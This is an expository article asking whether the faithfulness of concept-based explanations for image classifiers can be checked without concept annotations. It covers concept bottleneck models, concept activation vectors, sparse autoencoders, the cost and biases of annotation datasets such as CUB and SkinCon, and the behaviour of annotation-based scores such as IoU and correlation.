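# Can the faithfulness of concept-based explanations be checked without concept annotations? Qualitative inspection and quantitative scores compared

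## What does a concept-based explanation claim, and what would make it faithful?

An image classifier is a neural network that turns the pixels of a picture into one score per class. It computes these scores through millions of multiplications and additions, and the intermediate numbers have no labels saying what they mean. A concept-based explanation explains the network's output in terms of properties that people understand, such as "striped" or "curved beak", usually with a weight for how much each property counts. An older tool, the attribution map, is a heat map of how much each part of the picture contributed to a score. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FaCT* that such a map shows where the important evidence is, but not which concept the network uses.

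An explanation is faithful, roughly, if it describes what the network actually does. This is hard to check because few datasets contain concept annotations, which are human records of whether (and sometimes where) a concept appears in a picture. How much can be checked without annotations depends on what the explanation claims, and even a short explanation makes several claims, some of which may be true while others are false.

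### Directions, scores and weights

Suppose a network that sorts bird photographs by species labels one photograph as a scarlet ibis, a wading bird with a long down-curved bill and red plumage. An explanation attributes this label to "curved beak" and, to a lesser degree, "red wing". The numbers below are invented.

Just before its final layer, the network has reduced the photograph x to a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, h(x), the activations of that layer. One can read the list as a point in a space with a few hundred dimensions. If photographs with curved beaks tend to lie toward one side of that space, an arrow v pointing to that side can serve as the concept's direction. The concept score of a photograph is how far its point lies along the arrow. For an arrow of length one, this means multiplying the matching entries of h(x) and v and adding up the products. An importance weight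 then converts the score into a contribution to the class:

ibis score ≈ (beak weight × beak score) + (wing weight × wing score)

Suppose the photograph scores 2 for "curved beak" and 3 for "red wing", with weights of 1.5 and 0.5. The beak contributes 3 points and the wing 1.5, for a total of 4.5. If the network's ibis logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) is 4.6, the two concepts account for nearly all of it.

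The wing has the higher concept score here but contributes less to the result. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, therefore warn against reading concept scores as importance. They treat a concept's weight as its global importance for the whole class, and the weight multiplied by the score as its local importance for one picture.

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a "virtual neuron", meaning any function that maps the activations to a single number, where a positive value means that the concept is active. A concept therefore need not be a direction in activation space. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" in much the same sense, including single neurons, directions and features that another network has learned.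 Under either definition, the same questions apply to very different methods.

### Where the concepts come from

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the concepts are part of the network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resized one layer to have one neuron per concept and trained those neurons to match human concept labels. The class prediction then depends on the picture only through the concept scores. For birds, they used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. A model trained on species and attributes together misidentified 19.9 per cent of the test birds, against 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network, and got about 3 per cent of the attributes wrong. A user can overwrite a concept score ("this beak is straight") and see how the species prediction changes. A CBM needs concept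 labels for its training pictures. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes the CUB labels as class-level, meaning that every training photograph of a species has the same ones.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, test whether a concept matters for a class without changing the network. An analyst collects pictures that show the concept, adds a set of random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector (CAV). For each picture of the class, they compute how the class score would change if the activations moved a tiny step along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of these pictures for which the class score would rise. Thirty pictures per concept sufficed in one of their tests. Because a random set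 of pictures also yields a vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and reject the concept unless its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5.

The post-hoc CBM combines the two ideas. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) freeze a trained network, build a bank of CAVs from 50 pairs of pictures per concept, and compute each concept score as ⟨h(x), v⟩ / ‖v‖², the projection of the activations onto the CAV. They then train a new linear classifier with few non-zero weights on these scores. The concept pictures may come from a different dataset, and the CAV may even come from a text description, using a model trained on pictures and captions. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists a simpler way to obtain a concept vector, which is to take the difference between the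 average activations of positive and negative examples. The post-hoc CBM is a new classifier and may behave differently from the original one. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1 to 52.0 per cent. A hybrid version restored it to 68.0 per cent by adding a residual term that works on the raw activations, but that term's contribution to the prediction isn't tied to any concept.

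Unsupervised methods look for recurring patterns in the activations without using example pictures. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, survey the main ones. Some cluster the activations of image patches and treat each cluster as a concept. Others use matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of activations as the product of two smaller tables, one for the concept directions and one for how strongly each patch expresses them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does something similar with a large dictionary of directions V. It computes codes u = ReLU(Wh + b), where W and b are learned and ReLU sets negative values to zero, then rebuilds the activations as h ≈ uV, with only a few entries of u allowed to be active at a time. Finally, a person or a language model examines the inputs that activate a feature most and writes a label.

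An SAE can also be part of the classifier. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues route the prediction through the SAE's features in a specially designed network, so each class score is exactly the sum of the concept contributions. In one of their examples, a feature for the colour yellow contributes 4.3 per cent of the "school bus" score.

### Four claims in one sentence

"Scarlet ibis, because of the curved beak and the red wing" sounds like one statement, but it contains at least four.

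The first claim is that the concept scores and their weights reproduce what the network computes, which is called output faithfulness. In the example, this is the match between 4.5 and 4.6, which would also have to hold for other photographs and species. The match does not depend on the names "beak" and "wing". If we replace the beak score b and the wing score r with their sum and difference, the photograph scores 5 and −1, and weights of 1 and 0.5 again give 4.5. The totals agree for every photograph, because 1·(b + r) + 0.5·(b − r) = 1.5b + 0.5r. If somebody labels the sum "curved beak" and the difference "red wing", both names are wrong, but the explanation reproduces the output exactly as well as before. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) shows that a classifier can reach competitive accuracy even when the concept scores come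 from random directions and mean nothing.

Name correctness is the claim that a unit responds to the concept it is named after, and only to that concept. For Oikarinen and colleagues, a good name lets a reader predict which inputs activate the unit strongly and which do not. Their example is a unit that responds to pets, for which "dog" is too narrow a name and "animal" too broad. "Red wing" would likewise be too narrow for a unit that responds to red anywhere on a bird. A correct name does not guarantee that the unit affects the output. The activations may contain a direction that cleanly encodes curved beaks, while the final layer gives that direction almost no weight and the ibis score comes from the mudflat in the background.

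The third claim, grounding, is that the score depends on the part of the picture where the concept is visible. Aysel and colleagues distinguish this from presence. If "horn" is the most important concept for recognising a rhinoceros, a horn should be in the picture, and the heat map for "horn" should also fall on it. Suppose that in some collection of bird photographs, the species with curved beaks are exactly the species with long legs. A unit that responds to long legs then gives the right answer about the beak in every photograph, so comparing its answers with yes-or-no labels would not reveal that it relies on the legs. The opposite failure is a score that depends only on the beak's pixels but tracks the beak's length instead of its curve. The first failure is more worrying in practice. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of CBM trained on concept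 labels and found that they can have high accuracy on both concepts and classes but weak grounding.

Coherence, finally, means that the regions that activate a concept resemble one another across images. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), which introduced the clustering method ACE, requires examples of a concept to be perceptually similar to each other and different from examples of other concepts. Coherence is neither necessary nor sufficient for name correctness. The hooked beak of a parrot, the thin beak of a sunbird and the long beak of an ibis are all curved, so a unit correctly named "curved beak" may have regions that look rather different. A unit that responds to small patches of saturated red, on both wings and berries, is highly coherent, but "red wing" is the wrong name for it. Some coherent units match no entry in the annotators' vocabulary. Parchami-Araghi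 and colleagues found one for the masts of ships, which the part annotations they consulted did not include. Coherence also does not imply influence, since a unit can respond to the same pattern everywhere and have no effect on the class score.

Alshami and colleagues also measure leakage and purity. Leakage occurs when a concept score carries more information about the class than the concept itself does. Purity means that each concept corresponds to a single predictor.

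### Plausibility is something else

All four claims can be false even when the explanation sounds excellent. A birdwatcher who has never seen the network would have guessed "curved beak and red wing" from the species name alone. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The paper is about language systems, but the distinction applies to other models too. People given the false explanation for the ibis network that relies on mudflats would think the network competent, while the faithful explanation, "mudflat", would look like a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, such as when a judge relies on a model's forecast that a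 defendant will reoffend.

They also argue that human judgement cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who trust the nicer-looking highlights make better decisions, even though none of the highlights show what the model did.

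### Two definitions under one word

Researchers have turned the word "faithful" into formulas, and two of these formulas answer different questions. Write φ(x) for the network's output on picture x and E(x) for the explanation, meaning the concept scores together with their weights. To compare the two, Kumar and Ahuja use a surrogate s, a function that computes an output from the explanation alone. In the ibis example the surrogate is the weighted sum. An explanation is completely faithful, on their definition, if s(E(x)) = φ(x) for every possible input. Where it falls short, they measure by how much:

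Faith(E; d, s) = ∫ d(φ(x), s(E(x))) dx

Here d is a distance between two outputs, and the integral adds it up over all inputs, so a smaller value means a more faithful explanation. In practice, an average over test pictures replaces the integral. The definition does not specify s or d, and the choice matters because a sufficiently complicated surrogate may recover the output from scores that mean very little to a human reader. Kumar and Ahuja's measure, SURF, uses a plain weighted sum as the surrogate.

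Schmalwasser and colleagues define the faithfulness of a concept projection π, the function that turns activations into concept scores. If c stands for the true concepts in picture x, the projection is faithful when it minimises

the expected value of L(π(h(x)), c)

over pictures and concept labels from the task at hand, where L is a loss function that penalises disagreement. Such a projection, they add, recovers the intended concepts in expectation. That consequence needs the activations to contain the relevant information. If the frozen network has discarded the shape of the beak, some projection will still have the smallest error, and it will still be poor at detecting curved beaks.

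Schmalwasser and colleagues' formula includes neither the bird's species nor the network's output, and Kumar and Ahuja's includes no concept label. Output faithfulness compares two numbers that a computer can calculate from unlabelled photographs, so it doesn't depend on what "curved beak" means. Checking that a projection detects curved beaks requires a fact from outside the network, whether the beak in the photograph is curved, and a formula can only include that fact through a label.

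The difference also follows from what each pair set out to examine. Kumar and Ahuja study unsupervised descriptions of an existing network, which may not match its output. In a CBM without a residual term, the prediction follows from the concept scores by construction, but the scores may not measure the concepts they are named after. This distinction resolves the apparent disagreement between Kumar and Ahuja, who write that merging the explanation with the model removes the need for faithfulness checks, and Jacovi and Goldberg, who insist that "inherent interpretability" is a claim that needs testing like any other. The construction guarantees only that the prediction is computed from the scores, so Jacovi and Goldberg are right that testing is still needed for the concept names and the location of the evidence.

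### What "ground truth" can mean

A concept annotation for the ibis photograph, such as "curved beak: yes, red wing: yes", records what is in the picture. It would be the same if the network had relied on the mudflat, or if there were no network. People call such annotations the ground truth for explanations, which wrongly suggests that they record what the model computed.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, turn this into a requirement they call model relativism, under which the standard for a good explanation must be free to change when the model changes. A fixed annotation per picture violates it. If a photograph of a bird is annotated "curved beak", that explanation will score best both for a classifier that relies on beaks and for one that relies on backgrounds. Rawal and colleagues work with tabular data and the importance of individual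 columns, but they single out image classification as the field where such violations are common. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, accordingly classifies comparisons with human rationales as measures of plausibility. Such comparisons test a model's reasoning only on the assumption that a model which predicts accurately does so for the reasons people would give. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) likewise describes resemblance to human highlights as a common measure of plausibility.

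Jacovi and Goldberg say that human-provided gold labels should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. Taken literally, this rule would forbid Schmalwasser and colleagues' definition, which consists of agreement with human labels. Whether the rule applies depends on the claim being tested. It is sound for output faithfulness, because a label introduces an opinion about what the model should have relied on. For name correctness, the annotator supplies the meaning of "curved beak" rather than an opinion about the model, and without some such source there would be nothing to check the name against.

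Nobody has a record of an ordinary trained network's computation in terms of concepts. Anyone with access to the network can print every weight and activation, but they can't tell from those numbers alone which human concepts the arithmetic amounts to, and there is no independent list to consult. Kumar and Ahuja note that there is no "groundtruth" of faithfulness against which to compare an evaluation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

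The exceptions are systems built to have a known answer. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. Where accuracy stayed high, the network must have relied on the image. They call even this an "approximated ground truth", and it covers only two candidate concepts, the image and the caption.

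Others go further and generate synthetic activations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) explains that the true feature directions are then known, so they can be compared with those an SAE finds. One of its models contains 16,384 true feature directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) states that only synthetic models allow an SAE's quality to be computed against ground truth.

Results from such models give reason for caution about checks that need no labels. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on samples that each mixed a few of 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, using a dictionary of the correct size. Three of the SAE designs explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the true features, while a fourth recovered nearly all of them in one of the settings. On a real network, where the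 true features are unknown, an experimenter would have seen only how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations.

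## What do concept annotations cost, and how far can they be trusted?

Real photographs don't come with a list of their features, so checking a concept's name usually requires people to look at pictures and record what they see. A full set of annotations has one entry for every picture-concept pair. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) estimate that a task with m concepts costs m times as much to annotate.

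### What a full set takes

The bird dataset CUB has 11,788 images and originally had 312 attributes, so labeling every attribute in every image means about 3.7 million entries. *Training object class detectors with click supervision* (2017) cites 1.5 seconds as the time a crowd worker needs to judge whether an image contains a given kind of object. At that speed, the CUB entries would take about 1,500 hours. The actual time is probably longer, since judging the shape of a beak is probably slower than spotting a car.

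Multiplying the number of images by the number of concepts overstates the labour when an annotator can label many concepts in one look at an image. In *SkinCon*, Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) had a dermatologist label 3,230 photographs of skin disease with 48 clinical terms, such as "plaque" and "erosion". The dermatologist ticked the terms that applied to each photograph instead of answering 48 separate questions.

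Marking where a concept appears in a picture costs extra, though a rough location can be cheap. In the click study, crowd workers took 1.87 seconds on average to click on the centre of an object. Collecting two clicks for each kind of object in each training and validation picture of PASCAL VOC 2007, which covers 20 kinds of object, cost $75.40 in total. A click is enough to test whether a heat map peaks near a bird's beak. Measuring how much of the heat falls on the beak requires a mask, which marks every pixel of the beak and takes longer to draw.

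Specialised fields need experts to annotate concepts. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) reports that a domain expert spent nearly six months annotating 300 biomedical abstracts with concepts from a technical vocabulary. Images can be much faster to annotate than texts, but there may be far more of them. *Learned representation-guided diffusion models for large-image generation* (2023) reports that a pathologist took 5 to 10 seconds to write a brief description of each small patch from breast cancer slides. At 10 seconds each, describing all 15 million patches in the collection would take about 40,000 hours, or roughly twenty years of full-time work.

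When only one expert annotates each picture, mistakes go unnoticed. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 14 dermatologists marked features and image regions on 3,611 pictures of moles and melanomas. At least two of them annotated each lesion, and one annotated the entire set. The annotators knew each diagnosis and were asked to explain it, and the final labels include every feature any of them marked. Both choices favour features that a dermatologist expects to accompany the diagnosis. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), 17 specialist radiologists from 10 institutions provided three independent reviews per X-ray study, but they only had to accept or reject labels a language model had already extracted.

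The checks on SkinCon show how hard it is to tell whether concept labels are accurate. A second dermatologist reviewed 323 pictures and agreed with 1,056 of the 1,082 concepts marked on them, or 97.6 per cent. The reviewer saw only the concepts already ticked, so this check could not reveal omissions. Two other dermatologists labelled 956 pictures from scratch and agreed with the original labels 94 per cent of the time. If that figure counts absent concepts as well as present ones, it is weaker evidence than it seems, because an average SkinCon picture has only about three of the 48 concepts, and a rater who ticked nothing would also agree about 94 per cent of the time.

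### Two sets of labels for the same birds

CUB is the most widely used concept dataset in research on concept bottleneck models. Skirzyński and colleagues counted 123 papers on these models since 2020, and 72 of them used it. The next most common, a collection of animal pictures called AwA2, appears in 22.

In the original CUB, a single worker on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk examined each photograph, recorded whether each attribute was present, and rated their certainty from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). Koh and colleagues later took a majority vote over the photographs of each species, gave every photograph of that species the winning answers, and dropped attributes present in too few species. This left the 112 concepts that most later work uses.

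*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) finds that the two sets of labels for these 112 concepts agree on about 82 per cent of photograph-concept pairs. Keeping only the answers with the highest certainty discards almost half of the pairs and raises agreement to just 84 per cent, so workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreement.

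Some of the disagreement is about visibility. If a species has black legs, its label is "black legs" even when grass hides them in the photograph, but the worker doesn't mark legs they can't see.

The majority vote causes further conflicts by erasing differences within a species. In an invented example, a species has 59 photographs, 35 of red males and 24 of brown females. The vote assigns "red wing" to all 59 and removes "brown wing" from the 24 where the worker correctly saw it. In nearly two thirds of all conflicts, the worker marked a concept that the species-level label lacks, as one would expect if the vote erases minority appearances.

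The workers also make mistakes. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph for which a worker marked concepts for the body and tail, although only the head is visible.

A vote over some 59 photographs cancels many individual mistakes, so a species-level label may describe the bird better than a per-image label does, even if it describes the photograph worse. Consistent with this, standard concept bottleneck models trained on the per-image labels matched those labels on about 80 per cent of test pairs, but matched the species-level labels, which they had never seen, on about 84 per cent. The networks may have learned the attributes and averaged out the workers' errors, or they may have learned to recognise the species and predict its typical attributes. These numbers can't distinguish between the two explanations.

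The second possibility is a serious problem for using the species-level labels as a test. A model that identifies the species and outputs its list of attributes gets every concept right without detecting the beak. Ordinary concept bottleneck models reach about 95 per cent accuracy on the species-level labels but about 81 per cent on the per-image ones. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can only score far above 82 per cent on species-level labels by predicting concepts from the species, because a predictor that followed the workers' judgements would get no higher than that. The threshold is less exact than this suggests, since a perfect observer would not repeat the workers' mistakes.

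### How much the concepts reveal about the species

Saralajew and colleagues also tested how well classifiers could identify the species from the concept annotations alone. They trained three kinds of classifier on the 112 yes-or-no answers for each photograph. The best, a small neural network, identified 37.5 per cent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing. The researchers left out the species-level labels because each species has a unique list of them, so a classifier could look the species up.

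Widely used concept bottleneck models exceed 70 per cent on the same task. Some of the accuracy above 37.5 per cent could still come from the concepts rather than from other information in the image. The classifiers relied on the crowd workers' answers, including their errors, while an image model uses the image of the wing itself. Yes-or-no answers also discard degrees. "Red wing: yes" covers both scarlet and rust, so a network that measured how red the wing is could tell more species apart using wing colour alone.

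When the experimenters hid every answer below the highest certainty, accuracy fell because the classifiers lost more information than they gained in reliability, so removing doubtful answers doesn't give a cleaner limit either. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5 per cent as the centre of a reference band. A model with 70 per cent accuracy is using something that the annotations don't contain, and other tests are needed to show whether that is a finer measurement of the wing or the look of the whole bird.

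### Errors that raters share

Other datasets have problems similar to CUB's. Of the ten datasets they found most often in this literature, Skirzyński and colleagues class eight as having subjective concepts, six as having noisy annotations and five as having missing annotations.

Adding raters helps when they make different mistakes, because a vote can then cancel them, but not when everyone misses the same thing. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared SkinCon's annotations on light and dark skin within the same disease. The odds of an erythema (skin redness) label were 0.17 times as high on dark skin. If 60 per cent of the light-skin pictures of a disease had the label, about 20 per cent of the dark-skin pictures would have it. The odds of a label on dark skin were 6.2 times as high for darkened patches and 4.5 times as high for lightened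 ones. Small bumps and scaling, which don't depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

Part of this pattern may be real, since darker skin more often changes colour after inflammation. The redness result looks more like omission, because redness is harder to see on dark skin in a photograph. Li and colleagues checked the labels against captions of the same pictures that dermatologists had reviewed. Of 643 pictures that SkinCon labels as free of erythema (redness), 188 have captions that mention it. There were too few pictures of dark skin to show whether these likely omissions are more common there. The captions may also share the bias, because the dermatologists who reviewed them saw the same photographs.

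A concept model trained on SkinCon learned the pattern. On unseen pictures, its odds ratio for erythema was 0.25, although the pictures were its only source of information about skin tone. A model like this can therefore be wrong about the patients even when it closely matches its labels.

Li and colleagues then tried three automatic detectors of label errors, which use a trained model's disagreement or uncertainty to flag suspicious labels. All three were worse at finding the likely erythema omissions than a baseline that used only how often SkinCon marks redness for that disease. The comparison may somewhat favour the baseline, since dermatologists may mention redness because they expect it with a disease. But the detectors may also have failed because they depend on a model trained on the labels under test. If that model has learned to miss faint redness, its predictions will match the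 labels that wrongly omit it.

### Concepts missing from the list

Even perfect annotations cover only the concepts that somebody decided to record. The ship-mast feature that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found has no counterpart in PartImageNet, a dataset of pictures with masks for the parts of objects. Another feature they found responds to the stripe of pale fur on a dog's face. PartImageNet annotates parts of dogs, but not in that much detail. They also found features for grass, helmets and minivan windows, none of which the annotations include.

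In these cases, features match the annotations poorly because of the vocabulary chosen. An analyst who tests features only by their overlap with the annotated parts would call the ship-mast feature inconsistent, even though it consistently responds to masts. Adding "mast" to the vocabulary would fix that case, but nobody knows in advance which concepts a network will use.

A short concept list also limits what any explanation can express. PartImageNet has 40 part concepts for 158 classes. Forty yes-or-no labels could in principle distinguish that many classes, but many of the classes share coarse parts such as head, body and tail. When Alshami and colleagues gave a classifier the true part labels, it named the right class only about 12 per cent of the time. Models restricted to yes-or-no concept predictions reached 9 to 10 per cent accuracy, even though 98 per cent of those concept predictions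 were correct.

Models that pass on graded scores or richer internal representations reached 71 to 75 per cent, close to the 77 per cent of an ordinary network. Graded evidence about 40 coarse parts is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so most of the useful information is probably unrelated to the named parts. An explanation of these models in terms of heads and tails would be badly incomplete, and their excellent concept accuracy does not reveal this.

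### Different labelled pictures, different explanations

When a network's training pictures have no annotations, analysts often use labelled pictures from another source, known as a probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters. They explained one scene-classification network twice with the same methods, first using annotated pictures from the ADE20k dataset and then from Pascal.

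One method approximated the network's predictions with a weighted sum of the concepts present in the picture. Its top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when it used the ADE20k dataset, but plaything and road when it used Pascal. Another method, NetDissect, labels a neuron with the annotated concept that best matches the regions where the neuron is active. The two datasets produced very different labels for 60 of 123 neurons. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other.

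Some of this is vocabulary mismatch again, because a method can only use the concepts in its probe dataset. But the results also differed for concepts that both datasets contain. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each dataset and measured the cosine between the two vectors for each concept, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.08. The vectors separated pictures with and without the concept fairly well within their own datasets, so the low average isn't simply due to bad vectors.

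A likely reason is that the two collections differ in what appears alongside the concept. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal pictures and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k pictures, and a classifier that learns "dog" from one collection may also pick up sofas or lawns. The low cosine similarity slightly exaggerates the problem, because two vectors can differ mainly in directions along which the activations hardly vary and still rank pictures in much the same order. But a TCAV score depends on how the class score changes along the vector, so it can differ even when the rankings are nearly the same.

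Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data. This removes much of the saving from reusing existing annotations, because a hospital with unlabelled scans can't just use someone else's labelled ones.

They also found that many concepts were harder to learn than the classes those concepts were supposed to explain. On a scale that corrects for how common each label is, the median predictor scored 2.3 per cent for CUB concepts and 65.9 per cent for CUB species. In one of their examples, the explanation for "bathroom" consists of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". It is hard to believe that a network recognises the room through objects it detects less reliably than the room itself. Inconsistent labels probably account for part of the difference, since no predictor can score well against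 them.

### What is lost without them

How much harm label noise does depends on whether the model makes the same mistakes as the annotators. Suppose that a unit is right about a concept in a share a of the pictures, the annotator is right in a share b, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If the annotator is right 90 per cent of the time, a perfect unit scores 90 per cent and a unit that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 74 per cent. Both scores are too low, but the better unit still ranks higher. A unit that has learned the annotator's mistakes, as the skin model may have done with faint redness, can score 100 per cent and rank above the perfect unit, even though it is wrong in a tenth of the pictures.

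Testing output faithfulness doesn't require concept annotations. Testing coherence without them loses little and may even work better, since a test restricted to annotated parts would reject the ship-mast feature for the wrong reason.

How much missing annotations matter for grounding depends on their kind. Labels like the species-level ones in CUB give no location and may describe parts that the photograph doesn't show, so a researcher loses very little without them. Keypoints and masks matter more, because without some record of where the beak is, there is nothing to compare a heat map for "curved beak" with.

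Wrong or missing labels most affect checks of whether a concept's name is correct. If the errors in per-image labels are independent, the labels can still show that one unit detects curved beaks better than another, even if neither unit's score is accurate. Without labels from people or another model, this comparison is impossible.

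## What do annotation-based scores measure?

An annotation-based score is a number computed by comparing a concept unit with labels that people have given to pictures. The choice of formula matters a great deal, because some common formulas give almost the same score to a good unit and a useless one, and most ignore where in the picture the unit's evidence lies.

### Agreement with yes-or-no labels

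Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs are labeled "curved beak", and a unit with that name is active in 120 photographs, 80 of which have the label. The unit then has 80 hits, 40 false alarms, 20 misses and 9,860 correct rejections, which are photographs without the label in which the unit is inactive.

Concept accuracy is the share of photographs in which the unit and the label agree:

concept accuracy = (hits + correct rejections) / all photographs = 9,940 / 10,000 = 0.994

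A unit that is never active would score 0.99, because 9,900 of the photographs lack the label. Intersection over union (IoU) leaves out the correct rejections:

IoU = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) = 80 / 140 ≈ 0.57

The inactive unit gets 0 on this score. The closely related F1 score counts the hits twice, which gives 160 / 220 ≈ 0.73. Oikarinen and colleagues show that F1 equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank units in the same order.

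IoU and F1 require a threshold above which the unit counts as active. Correlation uses the raw activations instead. If a is the unit's activation on a picture, c is the label (1 or 0), bars mark averages and σ is the standard deviation, then

r = average of (a − ā)(c − c̄) / (σ_a σ_c)

It is 1 if the activation is a rising straight-line function of the label, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them.

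All of these scores test name correctness, using the labels as ground truth. IoU can also test grounding if it is computed over pixels instead of whole images, as in NetDissect.

The inactive unit matters in practice. In the version of the Pascal-Part dataset that Alshami and colleagues use, the average part (a beak, a wheel, a left ear) appears in about 9 per cent of the training pictures, by the counts they list. A model that always predicted that every part was absent would reach a concept accuracy of about 91 per cent. Five of the six models they tested score 96 or 97 per cent, a real but modest improvement. The sixth scores 77 per cent, well below that baseline.

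### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks for scores like these. Both start with a unit and the concept that describes it best.

The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with a probability of one half and recomputes the score. The remaining labels describe a concept that is too narrow, as "dog" would be for a unit that responds to all pets, so the score should fall. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many positive labels. This makes the concept too broad, so the score should also fall.

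They repeat this for many units and record how often the score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score passes if it falls by that much for more than 90 per cent of units in both tests. The units come from eight settings in vision and language and include hidden neurons, final-layer neurons, CBM neurons and linear classifiers. A second version of the tests uses simulated units that match their concepts perfectly.

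Only five of the 18 scores pass both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the averages. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines the rates of false alarms and misses over all possible thresholds. Concept accuracy fails both tests. It fell noticeably for only 24 per cent of the real units when labels were missing and for 70 per cent when there were extra labels.

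Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a unit perfectly detects a concept that appears in 20 of 100,000 pictures, deleting half the labels makes the unit disagree with the labels in 10 pictures, so its accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9999. Doubling the number of labels instead lowers accuracy to 0.9998. In both cases, IoU falls to 0.5 and correlation to about 0.71. Accuracy barely changes because almost all of it comes from pictures that neither the unit nor the labels mark as containing the concept, and IoU excludes those pictures.

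Other scores fail only one of the tests. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random picture in which the unit is active has a higher label than a random picture in which it is inactive, with ties counting as half. In the example, the 20 extra labels are spread over 99,980 inactive pictures, so AUC barely changes. Another popular score is the average activation on labelled pictures minus the average on unlabelled ones. After half the labels are removed, the remaining labelled pictures still activate the unit fully, and the ten newly unlabelled ones barely change an average over nearly 100,000 pictures. This score therefore favours concepts that are too narrow.

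If a concept covers more than a tenth of the inputs, nearly all the scores fall when extra labels are added, as they should. The exception is the share of inputs activating a unit that have the label, which Oikarinen and colleagues call recall and many others call precision. It never falls, however common the concept is. But units in real networks are often active on far fewer than a tenth of inputs, and SAE features are rarely active by design.

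Sampling can also make a good formula unreliable. To save labelling effort, some researchers compute the correlation on a mix of a unit's strongest inputs and random ones. When Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2 per cent and 25 random inputs, correlation failed the extra-labels test. Half of that sample came from the unit's strongest inputs, where an overly broad concept makes no errors.

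Random changes to labels are a crude model of human mistakes, but replacing the random extra labels with those of a real broader category gave essentially the same results. Another test applied the scores to units whose concept is known, such as the output neuron for a class, and measured how well each score ranked the right concepts above wrong ones. On a scale where guessing gets about 0 and the maximum is 1, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and accuracy 0.72.

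They describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient. For example, cosine similarity passes, even though adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes the score without changing which pictures activate the unit most. The checks also cannot detect when a unit responds to something that always accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself, such as long legs instead of a curved beak.

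### Location, purity and leakage

The energy pointing game (EPG) tests grounding. It takes a heat map for one concept score, sets the negative values to zero and divides the heat inside the annotated region by the total:

EPG = heat inside the mask / heat in the whole picture

If 30 per cent of the heat for "curved beak" lies on the beak, the EPG is 0.3. Whether this is good depends on how much of the picture the beak fills, because a heat map spread evenly over the picture has an EPG equal to the share that the beak's mask covers.

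Purity tests whether each annotated concept has one unit of its own, which is related to the "only that concept" half of name correctness. Alshami and colleagues base it on the variation of information between a concept C and a unit U:

VI(C, U) = H(C | U) + H(U | C)

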